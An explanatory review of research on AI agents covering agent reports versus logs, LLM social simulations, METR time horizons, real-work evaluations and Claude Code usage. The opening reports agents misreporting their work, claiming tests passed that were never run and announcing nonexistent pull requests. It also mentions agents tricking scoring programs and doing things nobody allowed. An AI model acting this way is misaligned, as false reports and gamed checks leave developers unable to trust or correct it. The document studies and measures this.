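The final reports left out most of what the agents did. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the claims referred to about one action in eleven. A report doesn't need to list every command, but a developer who reads only the report learns little about how the agent reached its result. Another model, given only the report, could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even when each action was reduced to one of the six types.

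Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports drifted towards the plan when the agent had not followed it. They measured this by subtracting a report's overlap with the log from its overlap with the plan. If the agent in the example above reported that it had edited the file and run the tests, its report would overlap fully with the plan but only half with the log. Across sessions, this index had a correlation of 0.55 with divergence.

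Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and the index cannot be positive. The more informative result is that agents that departed furthest from their plans tended to write reports that resembled the abandoned plan more than the work done, which the formula does not guarantee.

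How often the reports were false is less clear. A language model judged 35.3% of the claims to be unsupported by the log, but it agreed with a human reader on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the figure. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. The human reader found some clear cases. In one report, the agent stated "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it announced a new pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project, when the log contained no command to create one.

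## What the social science studies of agent-like models show

Most social science studies that use language models involve no tool calls, unlike the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) places three uses of language models at the agent-like level of its ladder: repeating experiments, simulating survey answers, and measuring attributes such as psychological traits. Systems at this level can have memory and tools, but in most of the studies it cites, researchers gave a model a short description of a person and a question, and recorded the answer.

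### Simulated voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, wrote thousands of first-person backstories for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each backstory described a real participant in the American National Election Studies, a large survey, using up to ten facts such as age, race, party and church attendance. The backstory ended with an unfinished sentence like "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates and counted the more likely one as the vote.

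These votes matched those the participants reported in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, even though GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. Many were easy to guess because the backstory stated the person's party. In 2020, agreement was 97% for strong partisans but 53% for independents, which is close to chance. Argyle and colleagues note that independents are hard to predict in any case. They aim to reproduce a group's pattern of answers and don't claim that the model can simulate a particular person.

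In one test, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people did write.

### Classic experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave the model even less information, just a title and a surname. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The prompt described an offer and ended with "Ms. Huang decides to". Aher and colleagues then calculated

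**acceptance rate = p("accept") / (p("accept") + p("reject"))**

The denominator is the share of valid answers. Because models are sensitive to wording, the researchers adjusted each prompt until this share was close to 1, and only then looked at the results. This kept them from choosing wording that gave the result they wanted. With the largest model, the simulated players nearly always accepted half the money or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing, much as people do. The smallest model's acceptance rate hardly depended on the offer.

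Newer models were too accurate when they simulated ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions. Asked to estimate the melting point of aluminium, most of the simulated people gave exactly 660 °C. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that training models to be truthful causes it. Making a model better at tasks can therefore make it worse at simulating the average person.

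*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) used more explicit personas. In a game about dividing money, the prompts described some characters as caring only about their own payoff, others only about fairness, and others only about the total payoff. The characters nearly always chose accordingly, which shows that the models follow instructions but tells us little about people. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from human players, even though the original experiment was almost certainly in their training data. Haase and Pokutta appear to cite this paper twice, under different lead authors.

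Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of the three types that best matched real players, by minimising

**error = ‖w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ − v_human‖²**

Each *v* lists how often a type chose the left-hand option in each game, and the weights *w* add up to 1. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish players, 37% who wanted the largest total and 10% who wanted fairness. In new two-stage games, the mixtures had an average squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. The researchers had not fitted the mixtures to these games, so this is better evidence of useful simulation. But the proportions came from human data, and the models supplied only types that behaved consistently.

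The paper's latest version, from February 2026, also shows that models can imitate weaknesses. When asked to put a price on a gamble, stronger models often gave its exact average value. When the prompt said "you are very bad at math", they made errors typical of people, such as overvaluing a small chance of a prize.

### Repeating published studies and predicting new ones

In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate 133 findings from 45 marketing experiments. They created 19,447 personas with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match the size and make-up of each original sample. Each persona saw the original advert or package and answered the original questions. A finding counted as replicated if it had the same direction and statistical significance as in the original study, or if neither study found a significant effect.

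The personas reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when an advert persuades young buyers but not older ones. Interactions often matter most to a researcher who wants to know for whom a message works. They are harder to replicate than main effects in studies with people, too, partly because they require larger samples, and 22 interactions are few to judge from. But *The AI interviewer* reports a similar gap in a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions.

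The personas also produced effects that people had not shown. For 24 findings, the human data gave little sign of an effect (original p-value above 0.1). The personas reproduced only ten of these and showed a significant effect in the other fourteen. A high replication rate is also ambiguous when some published findings are wrong, because an accurate simulation should fail to reproduce those findings.

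Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested prediction on a larger scale in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in 70 survey experiments, then compared its answers between conditions to get predicted effects. These correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The abstract of the later journal version, *Large language models can predict results*, reports that correlations stayed high for studies not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the whole success.

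A high correlation does not show that predictions are the right size. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points would correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3, despite being twice as large. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A researcher could use such predictions to choose the most promising of several messages, but would need to scale them down before using them to decide how many people to recruit.

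A model may not need to play a character to predict a study's results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, used GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large study of emotions and gender. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

### What the models' answers determined

The table shows how little most of these set-ups left open. None of them gave the model tools.

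| Study | Input | What the model's output determined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | A backstory of up to ten facts | Which of two candidates got the vote | 85–89% agreement with real votes |
| Aher and colleagues, ultimatum game | Two names and an offer | Whether to accept | Close to human acceptance rates |
| Aher and colleagues, Milgram experiment | A name and a growing record | What the participant did at each step | 75 of 100 obeyed to the end, against 26 of 40 people |
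| Horton and colleagues, money games | A motive and the rules | Which of two divisions to choose | About half the error of models without personas |
| Yeykelis and colleagues | A persona and an advert or package | Answers to fixed questions | 76% of main effects, 27% of interactions |
| Hewitt and colleagues | A persona and a message | Answers to fixed questions | Correlation of 0.85 with real effects |

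Most of these studies also depended on the model having no memory. Horton and colleagues showed the same persona several versions of one question, each with a different option described as the current policy. A human participant would soon have noticed what the experiment was about, but the model did not, because each call started afresh.

The Milgram simulation is the clearest exception. In the original 1963 experiment, an experimenter ordered participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", who was really an actor. Aher and colleagues had the model continue a written record of what a participant such as Mr. Wagner did at each of 30 voltage levels. A second model call classified the text as a shock or a refusal. A program then added the experimenter's scripted reaction, and the longer record became the next input.

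This loop was a workflow in the sense used earlier. It had a memory and repeated steps, but the learner existed only in the record. The model's text could end the loop early, and a script fixed everything else.

Some studies of measurement also use repeated steps. Haase and Pokutta describe work by Brickman and colleagues in which models played coders and analysts who interpreted qualitative data and discussed their ratings. The models responded to one another over several turns, but the researchers had assigned the roles and structured the procedure.

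The apparent pattern therefore holds for the best-known studies, which mostly collected single answers from a model playing a character. They provide evidence about how faithfully models simulate groups of people, but little about autonomy, because the model rarely had a next step to choose. Van Duijn and colleagues' definition requires an agent to observe the effects of its actions and adapt, which a model simulating a voter cannot do because it is never told the election result.

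Haase and Pokutta place Boiko and colleagues' chemistry agent (2023) one level higher, among systems that plan and act on their surroundings. They describe it as designing and evaluating experimental protocols, calling external tools through natural language, and coordinating complex workflows in real time. People still have to set such a system's goal and provide its tools. But a chemical protocol can fail even if it is convincingly worded, so the result tests the agent's choices in a way that a survey answer does not.

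Manning and colleagues (2024) built a similar system for social science that proposes hypotheses, simulates social situations to test them and interprets the results, without a person directing every step. Any autonomy in this system is in the part that does the researcher's work. The simulated people it studies can still be simple role simulators.

### Too little variation

Simulated people tend to be too alike. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20. Each player scores their own number, plus a bonus of 20 points if it is exactly one below the other player's. Choosing 19 therefore earns the bonus against 20, choosing 18 earns it against 19, and so on. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always chose 19 or 20.

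Horton and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-4 whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They ran each of 24 combinations of price and political view 100 times. In about half of them, all 100 answers were the same.

*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 language models on a word-fluency task, which involves listing words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none matched the full range of human variation, and neither did combinations of models.

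### Small changes to the prompt

In another of Horton and colleagues' experiments, 43 models had to choose between two applicants for a dishwasher job, one with a year's experience and one with none. Introducing a minimum wage raised the share of experienced hires by 8 percentage points. When the prompt also gave the typical wage for the job, the increase was about 27 points. Real employers would probably use that information too, so the difference isn't simply an error, but a researcher who leaves it out of the prompt may find an effect a third of the size.

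Persona descriptions can also have side effects. Anthis and colleagues point out that a prompt such as "You are a 40-year-old Hispanic man" may lead a model to write about ethnicity instead of writing as such a man would. In Horton and colleagues' tests of the snow shovel question, socialists judged price rises more harshly than libertarians, even in versions designed to break the pattern. But when the question was asked in other languages, "liberal" characters were slightly more tolerant of price rises than "moderate" ones, perhaps because "liberal" means different things in different countries.

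### Whether believable simulations are valid

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that more elaborate agents would help with these problems. It reviews simulations of many interacting characters, often with memory and planning modules, as in Park and colleagues' town.

Researchers have built social simulations from simple rules since the 1970s. Critics complained that the characters were too crude, and that a model with enough adjustable parts could fit almost any data. Language models help make the characters less crude. The second complaint is about validation, which means checking that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies rely only on people's judgements of whether the characters are believable, and that even the most rigorous studies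 don't adequately validate their simulations.

They argue that language models may make validation harder:

- Nobody can easily trace why a model gave a particular answer, and the same input can produce different answers.
- Models often exaggerate stereotypes, and they may repeat historical events from their training data when the simulation is supposed to generate events from the characters' interactions.
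- A character can recall something that never happened to it, which then affects the rest of the simulation.

The first point is especially serious for research that aims to explain social change. Several mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern, so a simulation can match the pattern without having the right mechanism. If the characters' behaviour is also unexplained, a researcher learns even less about the cause. The objection is weaker against studies like Hewitt and colleagues', which only try to predict results and check their predictions against real results.

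### The case for using simulations anyway

Anthis and colleagues accept many of these criticisms. They list five problems: too little diversity, bias for or against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers from processes unlike human thought, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They think all five can be addressed and that researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

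Anthis and colleagues propose giving the model much more information about each person. In a 2024 study they cite, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and put each transcript into the prompt. The simulated people predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulation would get 68% right. Anthis and colleagues also propose asking the model to predict like an expert instead of playing a persona. Neither proposal requires autonomy, and they explicitly include simulations without agency, citing Kenton and colleagues' paper on the causal test.

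Anthis thought that one more year of work could lead to substantial improvements (Stanford University, July 2025). Further training is one promising route. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). On studies outside the training set, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers.

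Work from 2026 has not removed the doubts about validity. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), which deals with susceptibility to misinformation, is about models that give attitudes too much weight and social networks too little, a bias that would matter in many simulations. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls on researchers to test the robustness of these simulations before basing scientific claims on them.

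van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated answers unreliable as a replacement for human ones and propose combining the two. In the simplest version of this approach, a model predicts the answers of a large group, and researchers survey a small random sample of the same group to measure its average error:

**estimate = average prediction + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample**

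If the model predicts 70% support for a policy, but support among the people surveyed is 10 points lower than the model predicted for them, the corrected estimate is 60%. The correction removes the model's average bias, even if its characters are stereotyped or too similar. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise, so the researchers have to survey more people.

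## How long a task agents can finish alone

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how much work agents can do without help by giving them tasks that people have already been timed doing. It reports the results as time horizons, and its chart of them has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence on AI progress. The measurements support a much narrower conclusion than people who share the chart tend to draw. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, these people often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

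### Timing people, then testing agents

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each came with written instructions and a program that scored the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.

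An agent then attempts each task six times without human help, within limits on time and tokens. METR chooses a harness that suits the model. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got the scoring program to accept a result without doing the work.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent runs, which in practice also depends on what its users ask for. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

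### From success rates to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

**log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t**

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher *α*. The log odds fall by *β* each time the task doubles in length, so going from one hour to two lowers them as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

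METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo (2025) gives in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to recover the whole curve:

1. At 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39.
2. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes takes log₂(137/25) = 2.45 doublings.
3. So *β* = 1.39 / 2.45 = 0.57.
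4. A task of eight hours is 1.81 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The log odds are −0.57 × 1.81 = −1.03, which gives odds of 0.36 and a success rate of about 26%.

The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of 26 AI systems, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, where the simple curve would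 predict about 60%. An agent that has failed a task will therefore often fail again if it is rerun.

### From minutes to half a day

The older values are mainly of historical interest. METR estimated most of these in January 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the last one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
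| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 closed half of that gap within weeks, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

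From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, with faster growth in later years. On the January 2026 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

By May 2026, the tasks were too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

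### The update of November 2026

METR published a replacement task set on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended work of the kind AI researchers do. METR now estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

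Progress looks different on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

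METR's staff considered none of the designs from the design task useful, but METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard for a competent design and a working researcher needs more than that before using one. On this reading, models have improved a great deal at designing evaluations but have not yet produced a design that METR's researchers would want.

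Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

The horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 older tasks. They estimated how hard each task was from the pattern of successes and failures across all 26 systems, and compared this difficulty with how long the task took people.

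Task length and difficulty for AI were closely related overall, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. A curve that allows for this nearly flat stretch predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curve did.

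This correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

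The implication for longer tasks is more worrying. METR's older set stopped at about 30 hours, and the relation between human time and difficulty may change beyond that. There could be another range, say between a week and a month, where difficulty barely rises with human time, and a model that reached the start of it would then seem to improve suddenly. Testing this requires enough reliable human timings of very long tasks, which are expensive to get.

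Human time is also less closely related to AI success in some other fields. METR found only a weak relation between the two in tasks about understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in April 2026 for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues for recording several properties of each task rather than human time alone. One is the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to complete the task, which may be easier to measure as tasks get longer.

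### How uncertain the numbers are

The range for Opus 4.6 in the table runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold difference. Cotra explains that the range is so wide because the set has few very long tasks, many of their human times are guesses, and the model solved nearly everything. When an agent fails only a handful of tasks, each failure greatly shifts where the curve crosses 50%. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that a developer could raise its model's horizon considerably if the model got a few of the longest tasks right, either through luck or through training too closely on similar ones.

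The human timings have gaps too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The gaps were worst among the longest tasks, with METR having timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were off in the same direction, by about the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR also counts only successful human attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people gave up on it. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

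The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler notes that if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, long tasks would appear shorter than they should, and the trend would be wrong too. The public data can't rule this out.

That analysis kept the set of tasks fixed, but the choice of tasks matters. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, and its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days as a result. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and regards the larger set as an improvement.

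Choices in the analysis have become more important as models have become able to complete more of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The evidence supports the direction and rough speed of the trend well, but it gives little support to a claim that one current model has a horizon of 14 hours and another has one of 18.

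### Unrealistically tidy tasks

Critics also object that METR's tasks differ too much from ordinary work. The instructions and files contain everything the agent needs, a single program checks whether the result is right, and the requirements don't change partway through.

METR accepts most of this and says its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs. It made them self-contained so the comparison would be fair to both the agents and the people. The people METR timed had never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need far less time. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a professional's ordinary day of work.

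METR's original study also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent worked on real issues from large open-source software projects and did substantially worse on judgments of the whole result than on automatic scoring. Missing background information is an unlikely explanation, because these projects hold their discussions in public and METR had checked by hand that the issues could be solved without private knowledge.

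METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar growth is good support for the trend, but the headline figure can't be applied to law, teaching or management because levels vary so much between fields.

### Work that users judge

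Figures from organisations that use agents for their own work avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for research tasks that its employees had delegated to agents. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

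OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on these tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% success, METR's chart would imply horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

The size of that gap is less certain than its existence. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. Jonas Moss, whose work Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in February 2026 that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude. The two sets of hours may not be comparable either. If OpenAI's figures are based on the time its own researchers would need, a three-hour task there could take METR's newcomers much longer.

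The mix of delegated tasks can also change, because employees choose what to hand over. As agents improve, employees may give them harder tasks, which would keep the success rate down even as ability rises. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with failing more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, since a system can complete some long tasks without being reliable on shorter ones. But anyone who heard only the announcement would probably expect a higher success rate.

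The research group Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

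An average of 82% with no task up to standard resembles the results on OSWorld 2.0, where agents earned most of the marks but finished fewer than half of the tasks. This matters to an employer because somebody still has to find and fix what is missing. Epoch AI also reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. When they compared their own output with better work by people, they preferred their own, which left them no basis for revising it further.

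Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that other scientists had worked on but not yet published, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the scientists who had worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, and the judges may have been harder to convince because they had their own view of how to answer them. Still, a lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain the rejections, because engineering is mostly what METR's older tasks measure and the agents did it without help.

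### Why checkable work comes first

This is partly because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each result quickly. It may take months to see whether a new research direction was a good choice, and experts may disagree even then. Developers can run far fewer attempts at such tasks, and the rewards are less reliable.

A quick check also helps an agent while it works. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one success. An agent with a test can run it after each attempt and stop when one passes. Without a test, it has to pick an attempt by its own judgment, and if it can't tell them apart, its chance of success is still 30%. On a smaller scale, the experiments on self-reflection also found that revision helped mainly when something outside the model could reveal an error.

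The measurement adds to the gap, because an automatic test covers only some of what a user wants. If a piece of software has ten requirements, the tests cover three of them, and an agent meets each requirement independently 90% of the time, the agent passes the tests in 0.9³ = 73% of cases. It meets all ten requirements in only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of cases, so its score falls by about half when a person checks everything. The difference would be larger if training rewarded only the three requirements that the tests cover.

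Whether work can be checked only partly explains how well agents do it. OpenAI's inference software can be tested like any other program, but the company's agents failed at most of the complex work on it. Such work probably depends on knowledge of a large system that is spread across many files and people, whereas checking a training run may require only a few graphs and logs. METR's tasks require neither this background knowledge nor judgment, so we can't tell from a low score on real work alone which of the two an agent lacked.

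The difference affects how people divide work with agents. OpenAI said in September that its agents write code and run experiments throughout the day, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Nobody has a quick test for those decisions.

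## How much agents decide for themselves in use

In its tests, METR gives agents complete instructions and then doesn't intervene. In ordinary use, people answer an agent's questions, interrupt it and refuse some of its requests, and the company that built it may allow only a few steps at a time. Agents also sometimes do things that nobody allowed. How much an agent decides for itself therefore depends on how much independence people give it and whether it goes beyond that.

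### Agents in company products

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents. In 68% of the systems in use, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Only 86 respondents reported on systems in use, and 60 answered the question about steps, so 68% means about 41 systems. Even in a random sample of 60, chance alone could move that figure by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

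The team also studied 20 systems through interviews, and 16 of them follow a workflow that the developers fixed in advance. One insurance system always looks up the customer's coverage, then reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model completes each step by itself but can't change the order. Under Anthropic's 2024 definitions, this system is closer to a workflow than to an agent. Only one of the 20 lets the model explore freely, and that system runs in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

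Developers told Pan and colleagues that they limit the number of steps because problems are complex, plans vary unpredictably and long runs cause delays. Some also limit what an agent can change. One agent that investigates faults in running software has read-only access, so it writes a report for an engineer to review. How quickly someone can check the work also matters, as it did for the tasks in the last section. Coding agents can run tests, but a mistake by an agent handling insurance may be noticed only after it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

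The researchers collected their data between April and November 2025, and developers may allow newer models more steps. Research prototypes in the same survey already ran for many more steps than the systems in use.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Usage records give more detail about one product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' software that calls Claude through Anthropic's API. For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

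The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

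The length of an agent's turn is a rough guide to how independently it works. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that divides the work among several copies of itself. Turns also get longer when a person gives the agent harder tasks, even if they supervise it as closely as before.

The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers from this that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious work. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth curve only modestly supports this, because the chart shows a seven-day average and users may take up new models gradually. Anthropic also compares its figures with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but concedes that the two aren't directly comparable.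 METR's estimate is based on a 50% success rate, so someone who needs the work to be right nine times in ten has good reason to check much sooner.

Anthropic's records of how its own staff use Claude Code are more direct evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself classified which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

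### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic found that as users of Claude Code gain experience, they more often switch from approving each action to full automatic approval, and that they also interrupt more often:

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
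| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, for users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, for experienced users |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 67%, on the most complex tasks | 87%, on the simplest tasks |

Users who review each command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they approve everything in advance, they have to watch the work and step in, which is why automatic approvals and interruptions rise together. Anthropic regards the interruptions as evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent. They may, but the figures can't show whether they step in at the right moments, and experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

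Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Users interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones.

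The researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through the API. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

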